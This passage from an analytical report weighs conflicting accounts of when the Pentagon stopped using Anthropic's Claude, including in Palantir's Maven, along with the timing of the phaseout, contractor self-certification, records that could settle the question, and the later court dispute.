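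Earlier reporting by Bloomberg described the military as relying heavily on Claude in Maven in late May. For Maven to have moved "months ago" by 10 September, the change must have come by about 10 July, which leaves about seven weeks. Palantir could have done this if it switched the model first and rebuilt the workflows later. Michael's account is therefore possible, but it would have required a fairly fast change during a war.

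The conflict has several possible explanations, all of them conjecture. Maven may have changed models at different times in different places. Several commands use it, and a model needs separate approval for each level of classified network, so one installation could have switched in June while another was still waiting. Michael's wording counts strongly against this, because he said "all of the Maven Smart Systems or Palantir work", but an official who relies on staff summaries can easily say "all" when he means the main installations.

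Leftover access to Claude fits the evidence better. Palantir's software can offer several models at once. Suppose a command made ChatGPT the default model in Maven in June but kept Claude as a backup. Michael's staff would count that command as moved, but an analyst whose saved instructions still called Claude would keep using it. Michael and the BBC's sources would then both be telling the truth as they understood it. But if the sources meant active use, a few forgotten workflows would not explain their account.

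The contractors among the sources may instead have seen Claude on their own companies' systems. A company that develops features for Maven could keep a test copy that includes Claude after the military's copy no longer does. Someone describing this to a reporter might say only that Claude was still in Maven. The removal orders also covered contractors' work for the Pentagon, so the same deadline would have applied to this use.

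An exemption is less likely because Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, could grant one only to a unit with no viable alternative, and Michael said Maven's users were already trying ChatGPT and Grok.

One side may also have been wrong. The sources could have been describing what they had seen earlier in the summer, or Michael could have repeated an optimistic briefing. Leftover access seems the most likely explanation, because it requires only that people used "transitioned" loosely. But if the sources were describing ordinary daily work at a military command, Michael's statement about Maven was false.

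### How late the Pentagon was

The statement came on 5 October, 220 days after Hegseth announced the phaseout on 27 February. That is 40 days more than a 180-day period, or 39 days more than six calendar months, so Qué! was right to call the Pentagon more than a month late. 정 overstated the delay as about two months, since 5 October is only 35 days after the end of August.

Qué! also said in its headline that nobody had explained the delay. Most of it, 33 of the 39 days, came from Davies restarting the 180-day clock in April, which moved the working deadline to 29 September. The Pentagon has not publicly explained why she restarted the clock, or why the announcement came six days after the later deadline.

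These figures all count the days until the announcement, but the Pentagon may have stopped using Claude earlier. Michael said on 10 September that about a tenth of the work had not moved, so use continued for at least 14 days after Hegseth's limit of 27 August. If the Pentagon's statement is true, use continued for at most 39 days after the limit. If the BBC's sources, as relayed by Hronika.info, are right, it continued for at least 32.

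The dispute over Maven hardly affects when the Pentagon as a whole stopped using Claude. If both of the Pentagon's statements are accurate, the last use came between 10 September and 5 October. If the BBC's sources are right, it came in the last week of that period. The Pentagon may simply have met its 29 September deadline and announced it six days later.

The dispute matters more for Maven itself, where the date Claude's use ended could differ by about three months. Anyone trying to work out whether Claude helped with a particular strike in August would need to know which account is correct.

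### What "ceased the use" leaves out

The wording of the Pentagon's October statement gives no last day of use. Ending use is also a lower standard than the one in Davies's March memo, which Judge Lin's August order quotes as telling officials to remove Anthropic's products "from all DoW systems and networks". If Claude was still installed somewhere on 5 October but nobody was using it, the statement would be true but the removal would be incomplete. The statement reportedly covered Claude's removal from Maven, but Maven is one of many Pentagon systems.

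It is also unclear whether the Pentagon is "using" Claude when a company uses it to write software for a Pentagon contract. The designation forbids contractors from doing this, but the Pentagon's statement may have referred only to its own staff and systems.

The largest conflict between the statement and the evidence may concern the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the agency could still use Anthropic's Mythos model in August despite the ban. Either the agency stopped using it before 5 October, the Pentagon did not count the agency's use, or the statement was wrong. No public evidence favors one of these explanations over the others. The problem was easy to miss in headlines that mentioned only Claude.

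The statement did not cover civilian agencies. Lin's order cites news reports from April that NASA had begun deploying Mythos and that the White House budget office was preparing rules to let other agencies use it. On 17 April Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together on the model, and in late August Lin wrote that the government was still discussing such work "in an array of sensitive contexts". So the Pentagon could have stopped using every Anthropic product while other parts of the government used more of them.

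### Who checked

Contractors mostly checked their own compliance. The Air Force Research Laboratory collected its contractors' answers through an online form hosted by Microsoft, Breaking Defense reported in July. The defense company General Atomics told its suppliers in April that it "may reach out to confirm your compliance", which does not commit it to checking anyone.

Contractors had to confirm different things in different requests. Mayer Brown found that some Pentagon offices wanted only a ticked box, and that one such form was so badly worded that a contractor could arguably tick either answer. Other requests were long questionnaires about subcontractors, products built on Claude and plans to use it in future. Some large contractors wrote their own versions for their suppliers. In one kind, the supplier had to either certify after a full audit that no Anthropic product was present,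 or admit to using one and attach a plan to remove it by a fixed date.

Many of the questionnaires cited the federal law against false statements, which gives contractors a good reason not to lie. But a contractor could still answer wrongly if it did not know that another company's software runs on Claude. The forms also differed so much that adding up the answers would not produce a reliable total. A company that ticked a box about one contract and a company that audited its whole supply chain would both be counted as free of Claude.

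It is unclear who checked the Pentagon's own systems. Davies was responsible for the removal and exemptions, and Michael reported progress to the press. Neither was independent. No outside audit has become public, and Anthropic had no way to check the systems itself.

### Records that would settle the question

Usage logs would be the best evidence. Claude Gov, the version the military used, records a risk score for every prompt. If those records are dated, as such records normally are, the last one on each network would show when people stopped using Claude there. The Pentagon could release that date without revealing any prompts. Logs from Maven would also show whether use in late September came from one test account or from hundreds of analysts.

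The companies that host the models should have records of when they deleted Claude or cut off its connections. That date shows when further use became impossible, which could be weeks after the last prompt. Palantir probably also has a record of when it changed the default model in Maven. If Palantir made the change in June and people kept sending prompts to Claude until September, leftover access would be the right explanation for the later use.

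Other records would help with the rest of the Pentagon's claim:

- Davies's exemption decisions, with their end dates, would show whether any unit had permission to keep Claude after the deadline.
- The list behind Michael's 90 percent would show what he was counting and what was left.
- Contractors' certifications, and the reports they must file on finding a banned product, would show where Claude turned up late.

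None of these would be complete. A log from a classified network would not show an engineer's use of a private subscription on a laptop, and an exemption file would not show an office that used Claude without asking for permission.

This kind of evidence has already become public for civilian agencies. Anthropic sued them, so the government had to give Lin internal messages about how the agencies carried out Trump's order. The messages show that Anthropic's models were "no longer available" on the Treasury's systems by the end of the first week of March, and that the Department of Homeland Security ordered firewalls to block all its staff from Anthropic's tools. Similar messages from the Pentagon's last weeks with Claude would probably answer most of the questions about Maven.

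### After the statement

There is no public sign that the Pentagon had resumed using Claude by early December, or that the two sides had reopened contract talks. Before the October statement, the administration was not entirely aligned on Anthropic, according to Curi (2026). Curi reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist on 3 September despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

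On 21 October the two sides were still "at an impasse" over the limits on military use, according to *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* (Vincent, 2026). The article covers a brief that 17 former national security officials filed on 20 October in support of Anthropic's request for a rehearing. They included Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, and two former national security advisers, Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan. The article does not mention the Pentagon's announcement of 5 October.

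The former officials argued that the Pentagon's security finding was a pretext, because Hegseth announced the penalty on social media before his staff had produced a formal justification. They also warned that the September ruling would govern how the Pentagon treats every defense contractor, since "no other court can revisit it". The Supreme Court could, in fact, revisit it.
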